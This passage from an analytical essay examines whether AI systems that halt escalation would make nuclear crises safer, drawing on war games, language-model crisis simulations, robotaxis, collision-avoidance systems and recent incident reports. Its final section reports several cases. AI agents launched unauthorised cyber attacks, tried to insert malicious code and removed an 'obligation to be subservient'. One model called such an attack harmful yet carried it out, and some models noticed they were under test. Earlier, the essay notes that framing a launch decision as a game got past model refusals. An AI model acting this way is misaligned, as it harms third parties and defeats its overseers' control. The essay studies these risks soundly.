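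Halts by AI systems might produce the same pattern, but the drone games can't show whether they would. The players had no live opponent, and they were military personnel, while politicians might make the real decision. They were also responding to a loss that had already happened, whereas a leader engaged in brinkmanship decides how much danger to create.

### Knowing what AI a rival has

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran in 2023. In them, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a nuclear state defending a small ally against a nuclear rival. The only difference between groups was that some had an intelligence estimate of how much the rival used AI, while the others did not know.

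The game had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses to a crisis from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. In the second, they had to respond to limited strikes on the ally, and in the third, to heavy conventional strikes that hit their own airfields and early-warning radars. The rival's moves followed a script that became more violent whatever the players did.

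Knowing about the rival's AI made little difference at first. Players who knew and players who didn't both mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and neither group was significantly more forceful overall. The groups also gave similar estimates of the nuclear danger. They differed most clearly in the last round, when players who didn't know about the rival's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, hoping to make up for what they didn't know and to end the fighting by escalating. Players who knew held back more, partly to leave the rival a way out.

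This fits the earlier worry about secret halts, since uncertainty about a rival's AI might lead to harsher action. But the evidence is weak, because CSIS made at least six statistical comparisons and found one significant difference. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, six comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

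The null results are also weak evidence, because with about 15 players in each group, a test would reliably detect only a difference about as large as the usual spread between individual players. These results do not justify the institute's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own". CSIS itself calls for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and a comparison with a rival that has no AI. Another limitation is that the AI in the game informed its owner's decisions and had no orders to stop.

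### An experiment on trust in a halt

The cheapest test would add versions to the Estonia story. In one, Russia's AI would stop any escalation that Putin had not ordered. In another, NATO would have such a system. A third should give Russia an AI that only tracks ships and aircraft, because people may react to any mention of AI in a nuclear crisis. If the AI that stops escalation calms people more than the tracking AI does, the difference is probably due to the halt.

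Surveys can measure fear, but respondents have nothing to lose, so a laboratory game played for money would come closer to brinkmanship. Suppose two players each hold $20 and compete for a prize of another $20. In every round each can stay or quit, and a player who outlasts the other wins the prize. If both stay, a computer randomly determines whether a disaster occurs, in which case both players lose all their money. The chance of disaster is 2 per cent in the first round and rises by 2 percentage points each round. A player may also have a halt, which cancels the disaster 70 per cent of the time and lets the game continue.

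Pairs of players would fall at random into one of five groups:

- Neither player has a halt.
- One player has a halt, and both know it.
- One player has a halt, and the other hears nothing about it.
- Both players have halts, and both know it.
- Both players have halts, and each knows only about their own.

Either player's halt could cancel a disaster on its own. Comparing the two groups in which both players have halts would show whether knowing about the other player's halt makes people bolder than knowing about their own does.

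The experimenter also needs to vary players' trust in the AI system without changing its halting behavior. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a reason to separate the two, arguing that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the risks states will take with AI in nuclear matters. One method is to vary how accurate players are told the system is. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared experts with language models in a US–China war game, did this with an AI weapon.

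Another method is to let each player watch ten genuine test runs of their own halt. If the halt works 70 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of players will see nine or ten successes, and another 15 per cent will see five or fewer. The first group should trust the halt more than the second, although the halts are identical and nobody has lied to the players.

Before each round, players would estimate their chance of losing everything. These estimates would show whether the halt weakens fear, and the round in which someone quits would show whether less fearful players go further. Experimenters should measure how much risk players accept, and calculate the danger from those choices, rather than rely on counting disasters. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate difference in accepted risk, they would need about 64 pairs in each group. They would need about 430 to detect a rise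 in disasters from 5 to 10 per cent.

Experiments could test the neutrality result described earlier. If players judge the halt accurately and keep adjusting, the true chance of disaster should be about the same with halts as without. If they ignore the halt, one halt should cut the chance of disaster in each round by 70 per cent. Most people would probably fall between these two cases, and players who had seen a lucky run of tests might face more danger than players with no halt.

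A group version could use the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which people pay to avoid a shared loss. Suppose six players have $20 each and must together pay $60 into a fund. If they fall short, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses whatever they kept. If everyone pays a fair share of $10, each player keeps $10. If nobody pays, each keeps $2 on average. But if a halt prevents half the losses, that average rises to $11, so the group does better by not paying even when everyone correctly judges how likely the halt is to work.

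To study delegation, the experimenter could have some players choose a program at the start to control their payments, while others decide each round whether to pay. This game would show whether people neglect a common danger when they trust a safeguard. But it has no winner, so it leaves out the rivalry that drives brinkmanship.

Officials should also play, in a more realistic crisis such as the South China Sea tabletop game described in Breaking Defense (2024), where the United States and China both deploy large forces of drones and uncrewed vessels. Both sides would need live players, who could become bolder after learning about a halt, unlike the scripted rival in the CSIS games.

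An AI opponent would be cheaper, but the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO Arctic war game, concludes that a believable one would have to represent leadership, institutions and strategic culture better. A computer could still decide at random whether an accident happens, so the umpires wouldn't have to judge how dangerous each move was.

Even officials would know that nobody was going to die, so the amount of risk they took in the game would be a poor guide to a real crisis. Differences between groups would be more informative because every group would be playing for the same stakes. If players who trusted their AI to halt saw less danger but quit at the same point as everyone else, the argument would fail because weaker fear would not have led to bolder action. If they went further only when their rival's AI had no halt, there would be much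 less support for the concern that two trusted halts would make each other's effects worse.

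## Simulated crises played by AI models

A leader who relies on an AI delegate to stop escalation needs to know whether it will. Researchers have begun to look for evidence by putting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into invented crises. In the studies below, the models mostly played national leaders or general advisers. None had orders to halt at a fixed point, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much a leader might overestimate the chance that an AI delegate would stop.

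In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, in no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a US–China war game. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

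### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In February 2026, Payne, whose 2019 essay compared brinkmanship with self-driving cars, published a much more detailed simulation. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One player led a state with better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led a state with a much larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a signal to announce and an action to take. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

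The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Payne scored the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at or above nuclear signalling, which scored 125, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

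The study's best-known number appears in the title of *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026). At least one side also reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, although Payne's count for that level includes threats against cities, which are higher on the ladder. Counting by game makes the models look more aggressive than counting by move. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose such actions at most 11 per cent of the time.

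### A ceiling on choices does not stop accidents

Claude escalated to strategic nuclear threats, such as targeting the rival's major cities and demanding surrender, in 64 per cent of its games. It never escalated to all-out war. In one explanation, it wrote that such a threat showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons".

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either, but accidents twice raised its choices to that level, which scored 1,000. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, scored at 950. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

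Payne's paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text explicitly attributes both cases to accidents, but several footnotes state that the model chose all-out war, and the figures for how often each model reached it include the two accidents.

GPT-5.2 always chose to stop short of all-out war, but two of its 14 games still ended in one because of what happened after it made its decisions. A leader who had watched only its choices could have concluded that the risk was close to zero.

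The LessWrong critique suggests that Claude was simply luckier than GPT-5.2, and some arithmetic supports this. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude reached exactly 850, two rungs below all-out war. If accidents are equally likely to raise the level by one, two or three rungs, two-thirds of accidents at 850 end in all-out war. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident each turn, a player would avoid all-out war over ten such turns only about half the time. Claude's avoidance of all-out war is therefore weak evidence that its ceiling was safe.

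The same assumptions show how much depends on where a player stops. The table counts only that player's own accidents.

| Highest action the player will choose | Rungs below all-out war | Chance of all-out war each turn | Chance over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final nuclear warning (950) | 1 | 10% | 65% |
| Threat against cities (850) | 2 | 6.7% | 50% |
| Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | 3 | 3.3% | 29% |
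| Nuclear attack on a military base in the rival's homeland (575) | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row come from Payne's rule that no accident exceeds three rungs. Real accidents have no such limit, so a low stop point would reduce the danger without removing it. A higher stop point leaves less room for an accident before catastrophe, even if the AI system obeys the leader perfectly.

The critique also objects that accidents in the game only made things worse. Payne chose how often they happened and how far they escalated the crisis, so the number of games that ended in all-out war is no evidence of how often real crises would. The models also had no chance to catch an accident, because the game changed their moves after they had made them. A real AI delegate might be able to cancel a mistaken order or turn a ship away from a collision. Its reliability depends largely on how many such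 mistakes it could catch, which Payne's game does not measure.

Payne's prompts invited the models to consider telling their rivals that an accident had happened. None did tell them, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of its own accidents, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would use this to secure its gains. Two governments with AI delegates could face the same problem. If one side's system halts after an accident, the other side's system may still be responding to what looked like an attack.

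### Rivals who counted on restraint

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced mild actions and then carried them out. It lost all four of these games against other models. Its rivals kept a record of its moves and grew bolder. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated de-escalation undermined its threats. The theory predicts this when a rival knows about a halt and trusts it, although these rivals were relying on a habit they had observed, not a limit anyone had set.

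Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It won six of its eight games with a time limit, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one of these games, losing meant the destruction of its government by turn 20, and it held back for most of the first 18 turns. On turn 18 it threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini noted the mismatch and predicted another conventional move. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

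Claude made a similar mistake when it was close to victory on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

In both games, a rival accurately observed its opponent's restraint over many turns and came to rely on it, but the restraint ended when the situation changed. Leaders would have the same difficulty judging an AI delegate from exercises and minor incidents, because its record would come mostly from situations in which it had little to lose by stopping.

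Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not have been the only cause of the escalation, because the scenarios with time limits differed in other ways. One told players that their regime faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Another told them that survival required striking first with nuclear weapons. A model that escalates after reading this may be acting on those statements rather than reacting to the deadline.

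Claude's announcements did not reliably predict where it would stop. Its signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. When it took actions scoring between 200 and 500, which include nuclear threats and tactical strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. A rival that trusted Claude's later signals because its early ones had been accurate would have expected it to stop sooner than it did.

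When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost ground. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. With one game for each pairing, this is only weak evidence that the outcome of a crisis between AI delegates may depend heavily on which systems the two sides use.

### Why no model gave ground

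Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Models de-escalated only by using less force. Payne suggests that their training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

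The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A player who conceded would lose territory to any rival who did not, and the rules did not reward ending the crisis with both countries intact. A player could also win by launching an all-out attack alone. The rules recorded mutual destruction, the shared disaster that brinkmanship risks, only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn.

Experiments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also point to the design of the game as a source of escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes simulated crises between two nuclear states with a long-running border dispute. The models playing the states found ways out of a crisis when they set their own aims, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the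 dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models themselves. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in more than the goals, since players also described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. If League and Dawson are right, giving an AI system something to win could make it less likely to stop short of catastrophe, a conflict Payne pointed out in 2019.

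Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' behavior reflects the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide a lot of information about models but little about people. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one to using them to predict how an AI system would behave, which is the question here.

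Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, thinks that Payne's abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation. Keay gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran it hundreds of times on conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. He reports, without giving figures, that nuclear use was usually limited and that most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. As in Payne's results, however, the first nuclear strike tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake.

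Models can be much more accommodating in a single round of chicken. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 379 chicken scenarios about risks from AI for *GT-HARMBENCH* and gave them to 15 models. On average, the models made the choice that was best for both sides combined 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 91 per cent of the time. A single choice involves no earlier losses to reverse and no approaching deadline, so a good score is little reassurance about a long crisis.

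### How well instructions hold

Elbaum and Panter came closest to testing an order to hold back when they reran part of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. In one version, they told it to write privately about ways to de-escalate before each move. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per game to zero.

The researchers conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their evidence for this is thin. The instruction set no limit, and some escalation continued. They ran each version ten times, and if the true chance of a nuclear action were one in four per game, all ten games would still pass without one about 6 per cent of the time. A lower average also doesn't show that the models would halt reliably, which they would have to do in the worst game as well as the typical one.

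Prompt wording can reduce escalation in larger models too. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated a non-nuclear crisis in which the United States pressured Denmark over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level.

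But small changes in wording can also undo restraint. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and did not mention casualties or morality. GPT-5.2, which had stopped short of all-out war in Payne's games, launched a nuclear strike in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language, even when it was already winning.

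Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the model in Payne's study, also had no firm limit on escalation in this test. When it was losing, it launched nuclear weapons in 97 per cent of runs in English. When it was already winning, it launched them in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the 40 per cent rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Neither instruction concerned nuclear weapons. A government that tested an AI delegate in one language, or with one set of instructions, might learn little about how it would behave with another.

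Some models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch, but they answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A refusal is a kind of halt, and someone on the leader's staff who wanted to get around a halt might also present the decision as a game.

AI models can give different answers when asked the same question again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times with the options shuffled. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions, and on 24 per cent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it, but nuclear threats were far more common.

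This much variation would be a serious problem for a government that wanted its delegate to stop before making nuclear threats. Consistency alone would not be enough, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on these questions, also chose nuclear use most often.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if two rivals use the same model, one side's tests might not show where the other side's delegate would stop. The study used single multiple-choice questions, which the researchers do not consider an approximation of real use.

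### Testing a halt directly

Newer versions have replaced all three models in Payne's study, and its 21 games in invented scenarios are too few to give precise rates. A direct test would give a current model a leader to serve, a goal, a written stop point and a rival that keeps pushing. It would include accidents the model might catch, and count a mutual catastrophe as worse than losing. Testers could then vary the goal and the deadline separately to see whether either makes the model fail to stop.

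League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times to find out what causes escalation, and testing a halt would take about as many runs. If a halt worked in 300 independent runs without a failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about one time in 100 under those conditions. More runs would narrow the estimate for that scenario but would not show how the halt performs in a different one. GPT-5.2, for example, could have played hundreds of games without a deadline and looked safe in nearly all of them.

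## Deployed machines that people expect to give way or stop

Self-driving cars brake for people in the road, and collision-avoidance systems tell airline pilots how to avoid each other. Both have been in public use for years, so their record shows how people treat a machine they expect to yield and whether automatic stops work when something goes wrong. Far less is at stake than in a nuclear crisis, but the people involved can lose their lives, unlike players in a war game.

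### Pedestrians and cars that always brake

Anyone crossing a road without a traffic light plays a game of chicken with the driver, though a collision is much worse for the pedestrian. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model these crossings when a computer is driving. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, who might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the model suggests that pedestrians could act "with impunity" around self-driving cars because the cars avoid risk by design.

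Suppose, for illustration, that crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −9,999. Stepping out is then the better choice whenever the chance of a collision is below one in 10,000. If human drivers would hit one in 1,000 of the people who stepped out in front of them, and self-driving cars would hit one in 100,000, the pedestrian should wait for the human drivers but step out in front of the self-driving cars.

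This assumes that pedestrians know whether an approaching car drives itself. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that self-driving and human-driven cars will share the road for a long time, and that people who can't tell them apart may still wait until they are sure a car has seen them. With the numbers above, such a pedestrian should keep waiting for cars to see them until about 91 per cent of cars on the road drive themselves. A government might protect its threats in the same way by hiding that its AI delegate would halt.

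In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines the year 2050, with self-driving cars everywhere and Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked. Pedestrians correctly expect the cars to give way, so they can be bold without many of them getting hurt, but they delay the passengers. According to the model, this delay could also put people off self-driving cars in cities.

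### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has already made its cars give way less readily. They used to wait at stop signs for everyone else and let other drivers in. One regular passenger told the Wall Street Journal that she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the cars would cross a double yellow line to get round such an obstacle. One man said a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front.

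Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and had to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The reason he gave was that passive cars disrupt traffic. He didn't say that people were exploiting them, although Bindley compares the old cars to a polite man who has grown tired of others taking advantage of him.

The article is better evidence about operators than about pedestrians. An operator whose machine yields too readily has a reason to make it yield later, even if nobody is exploiting it on purpose. Anecdotes from passengers and passers-by can't settle whether people exploit such cars, but researchers could investigate by counting how often people step out or cut in front of marked robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same junctions, before and after a software change.

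Waymo changed how soon its cars give way, but nothing in Bindley's account suggests that the cars stopped braking for people in the road. The company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have. An AI delegate could likewise press harder early in a crisis and still stop at the same point. But a rival who knew it would stop there could still ignore the pressure.

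Exploitation is probably a bigger problem in a crisis between states than on a street. A government that makes a rival's AI delegate stop might gain territory, not just the few seconds a pedestrian gains by stopping a car, and it can deploy a delegate of its own. Traffic law also gives Waymo reasons to keep its cars cautious, and police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. No police force supervises rival navies. Payne adds that a military machine built to get its owner's way "might just run you down", whereas Jaguar's car would protect a pedestrian whatever happened.

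On the other hand, robotaxis meet thousands of people a day, who can quickly learn when the cars will give way. But rival governments have few crises in which to learn how each other's systems behave, and a government can change its system between crises.

### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a US Federal Aviation Administration account of a 2002 collision, explains how TCAS should work. Suppose two aircraft with TCAS are above 20,000 feet, at the same height and on crossing courses.

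1. Each system sends radio queries to the other aircraft's transponder, a device that replies with the aircraft's altitude. From the replies it works out where the other aircraft is and how fast the two are closing.
2. It estimates the time left before they are closest. When this falls below 48 seconds, it warns the pilots so that they can look for the other aircraft and get ready.
3. At 35 seconds it compares a climb with a descent. It looks for the one that gives a safe vertical distance, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude.
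4. It tells the other system which direction it has chosen, and the other system takes the opposite one. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.
5. The pilots hear "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". They disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre by hand within five seconds, without asking the controller.
6. The system keeps checking, and can call for a steeper climb or descent or reverse its advice.

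The fifth step depends on people, who don't always comply. Older versions of the software more often told a climbing pilot to descend, or a descending pilot to climb, and pilots ignored most of these orders. Another instruction, "adjust vertical speed", always meant climbing or descending more slowly. Some pilots climbed or descended faster instead, which brought the aircraft closer together, so the designers changed the words to "level off". The protection failed even though the software's advice was correct, because pilots misunderstood or rejected it.

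The designers also had to choose how early TCAS should intervene. Earlier warnings give more protection but produce more false alarms. An AI delegate with an early stop point would have the same problem, and a leader might lose the contest each time it halted needlessly. After a few needless halts, the leader might start overriding the delegate.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer (TCAS).

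| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
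| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev was already starting to descend when its TCAS issued a climb command. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the contradiction. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller then told the crew the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

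Either set of instructions alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS advice would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed it accurately. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, as their training required, and this took them into the Tupolev's path.

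Überlingen is worse than the earlier two-sided example, where both halts must work and one working halt merely failed to prevent catastrophe. One crew's obedience helped cause the collision because the other crew did not make the complementary move. Two AI delegates could have the same problem if each halts by making a move that is safe only if the other side responds as expected. Stopping where they are may be safer than trying to evade.

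TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height, so TCAS never reversed its advice. The designers had set this condition to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification that, according to Eurocontrol's analysis, would have reversed the advice in time to avoid the collision if the Boeing's crew obeyed. A later version of TCAS included new logic for two aircraft climbing or descending together.

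The rules had not made clear whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, but another part prohibited any manoeuvre against TCAS advice. In the BFU's view, TCAS only makes sense if crews everywhere obey it, and stopping to consult the controller could use up the time needed to escape.

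In Zurich, one maintenance job had also disabled both the visual alarm that would have warned the controller about the conflict and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to ring Zurich. A separate audible alarm sounded in Zurich, but nobody in the room heard it. The second controller had gone to rest, and the one on duty was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed flight.

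Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* dates the change to November 2003 and notes that Japan had also asked for it after two of its airliners nearly collided in 2001. A government with an AI delegate would need an equally clear rule about who can override the halt, but that rule would be harder to keep because a president could change it in the middle of a crisis.

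### Pilots cooperate, but rivals hide their settings

TCAS works despite its failures, but it relies on conditions that rival governments would struggle to create. Both crews want to avoid a collision and neither cares whether it climbs or descends, so an arbitrary transponder address can settle a tie. When rival ships meet in a strait, the one that turns away may lose the contest, and no government would accept a rule that always made its own ship turn.

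Pilots also have no reason to lie about which way they will go. When one TCAS unit transmits its chosen direction, the other selects a compatible one. Between rivals, the same rule would start the race, described earlier, to commit first.

Aviation authorities can test TCAS units together because they follow a shared standard, but rival governments would probably conceal how their AI systems decide when to stop. Each government could test its own system many times without learning how the two would behave together. The dangerous combination at Überlingen involved two TCAS units, both working as designed.

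Stock markets solve this differently, because the exchange can stop everyone trading at once. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Some human investors made the crash worse by selling too. Exchanges already had "circuit breakers" that paused the whole market after a large fall, and after the crash they added breakers for individual shares.

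The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes something similar for military AI. Treaties would define a measure of escalation, based perhaps on the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapon. If that measure rose too fast, AI systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks but keep their sensors running. The essay acknowledges that no one on a battlefield has power over all sides, as an exchange has over its traders. An aggressor could also stay just below the trigger and slowly take what it wanted.

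The essay's answer is that the measure could include subtler forms of aggression, and that a defender might have to accept a short-term defeat to avoid a wider war. That would be hard for a defender who is losing territory to accept. The proposal also requires each side to trust that the other's systems have paused. If the defender's weapons stop and the attacker's continue, the breaker helps the attacker.

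### The Patriot and the Tornado

The year after a crew at Überlingen disregarded a machine that was right, an American missile crew made the opposite mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew trusted the computer and shot down the aircraft, killing both airmen. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had apparently failed.

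The American crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had little to check the computer's classification against.

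The soldiers in this case could have declined to fire, but they were a weak check because they relied on the same information as the machine. An AI delegate might have the same weakness if it used one set of sensors both to recommend attacks and to decide when to stop. A false report could then lead it both to recommend a strike and to assess that strike as justified.

The two cases suggest that how readily people should obey a machine depends on the harm that would follow if its order were needless. An airliner that climbs needlessly comes to little harm, but obeying a needless order to fire can kill people. An order to halt is usually closer to the order to climb, so leaders would do well to obey it by default. The exception is when a rival is waiting to attack during the pause, which a worried leader may believe in a crisis.

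The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law expects that commanders with only minutes to act will defer to an AI's recommendations, much as the Patriot crew did. It is less clear that they would defer to a halt, since a frightened commander would then have to wait instead of firing.

### AI agents that went further than anyone intended

TCAS and the Patriot each had a narrow task. Current AI agents can use software and the internet to pursue a goal in ways their owners didn't plan, and in 2026 developers and testers published reports of agents going too far. None of these agents was managing a crisis, but they resemble an AI delegate more than an aircraft warning system does.

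In September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour under a new disclosure framework. One agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more reports followed in October, covering incidents that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two as "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If failures can stay hidden for months, a leader can keep believing a system is reliable long after the evidence should have weakened that belief.

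On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of cyber skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

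The test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, so an ordinary user's agent would face more safeguards. The tasks also had no apparent solution because of a setup error, and AISI told Cyber Daily that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. But an AI delegate might well have a goal it can't reach by permitted means if its leader has ordered it both to win and to go no further than radio jamming.

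The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to forbid deceiving people, because the models' training should have covered it. A delegate's stop point would be explicit, but leaders can't list everything they don't want done. A delegate could stay below its stop point and still take a step its owners had never thought to rule out, which the rival might treat as a serious escalation.

In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. So a leader could learn little by asking a delegate whether it would stop. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave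 in real situations.

However, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases. Incident reports show that instructions and training sometimes fail to hold an agent back, but they can't show how often an AI delegate would fail to halt, because they leave out the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

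### Routine success and rare crises

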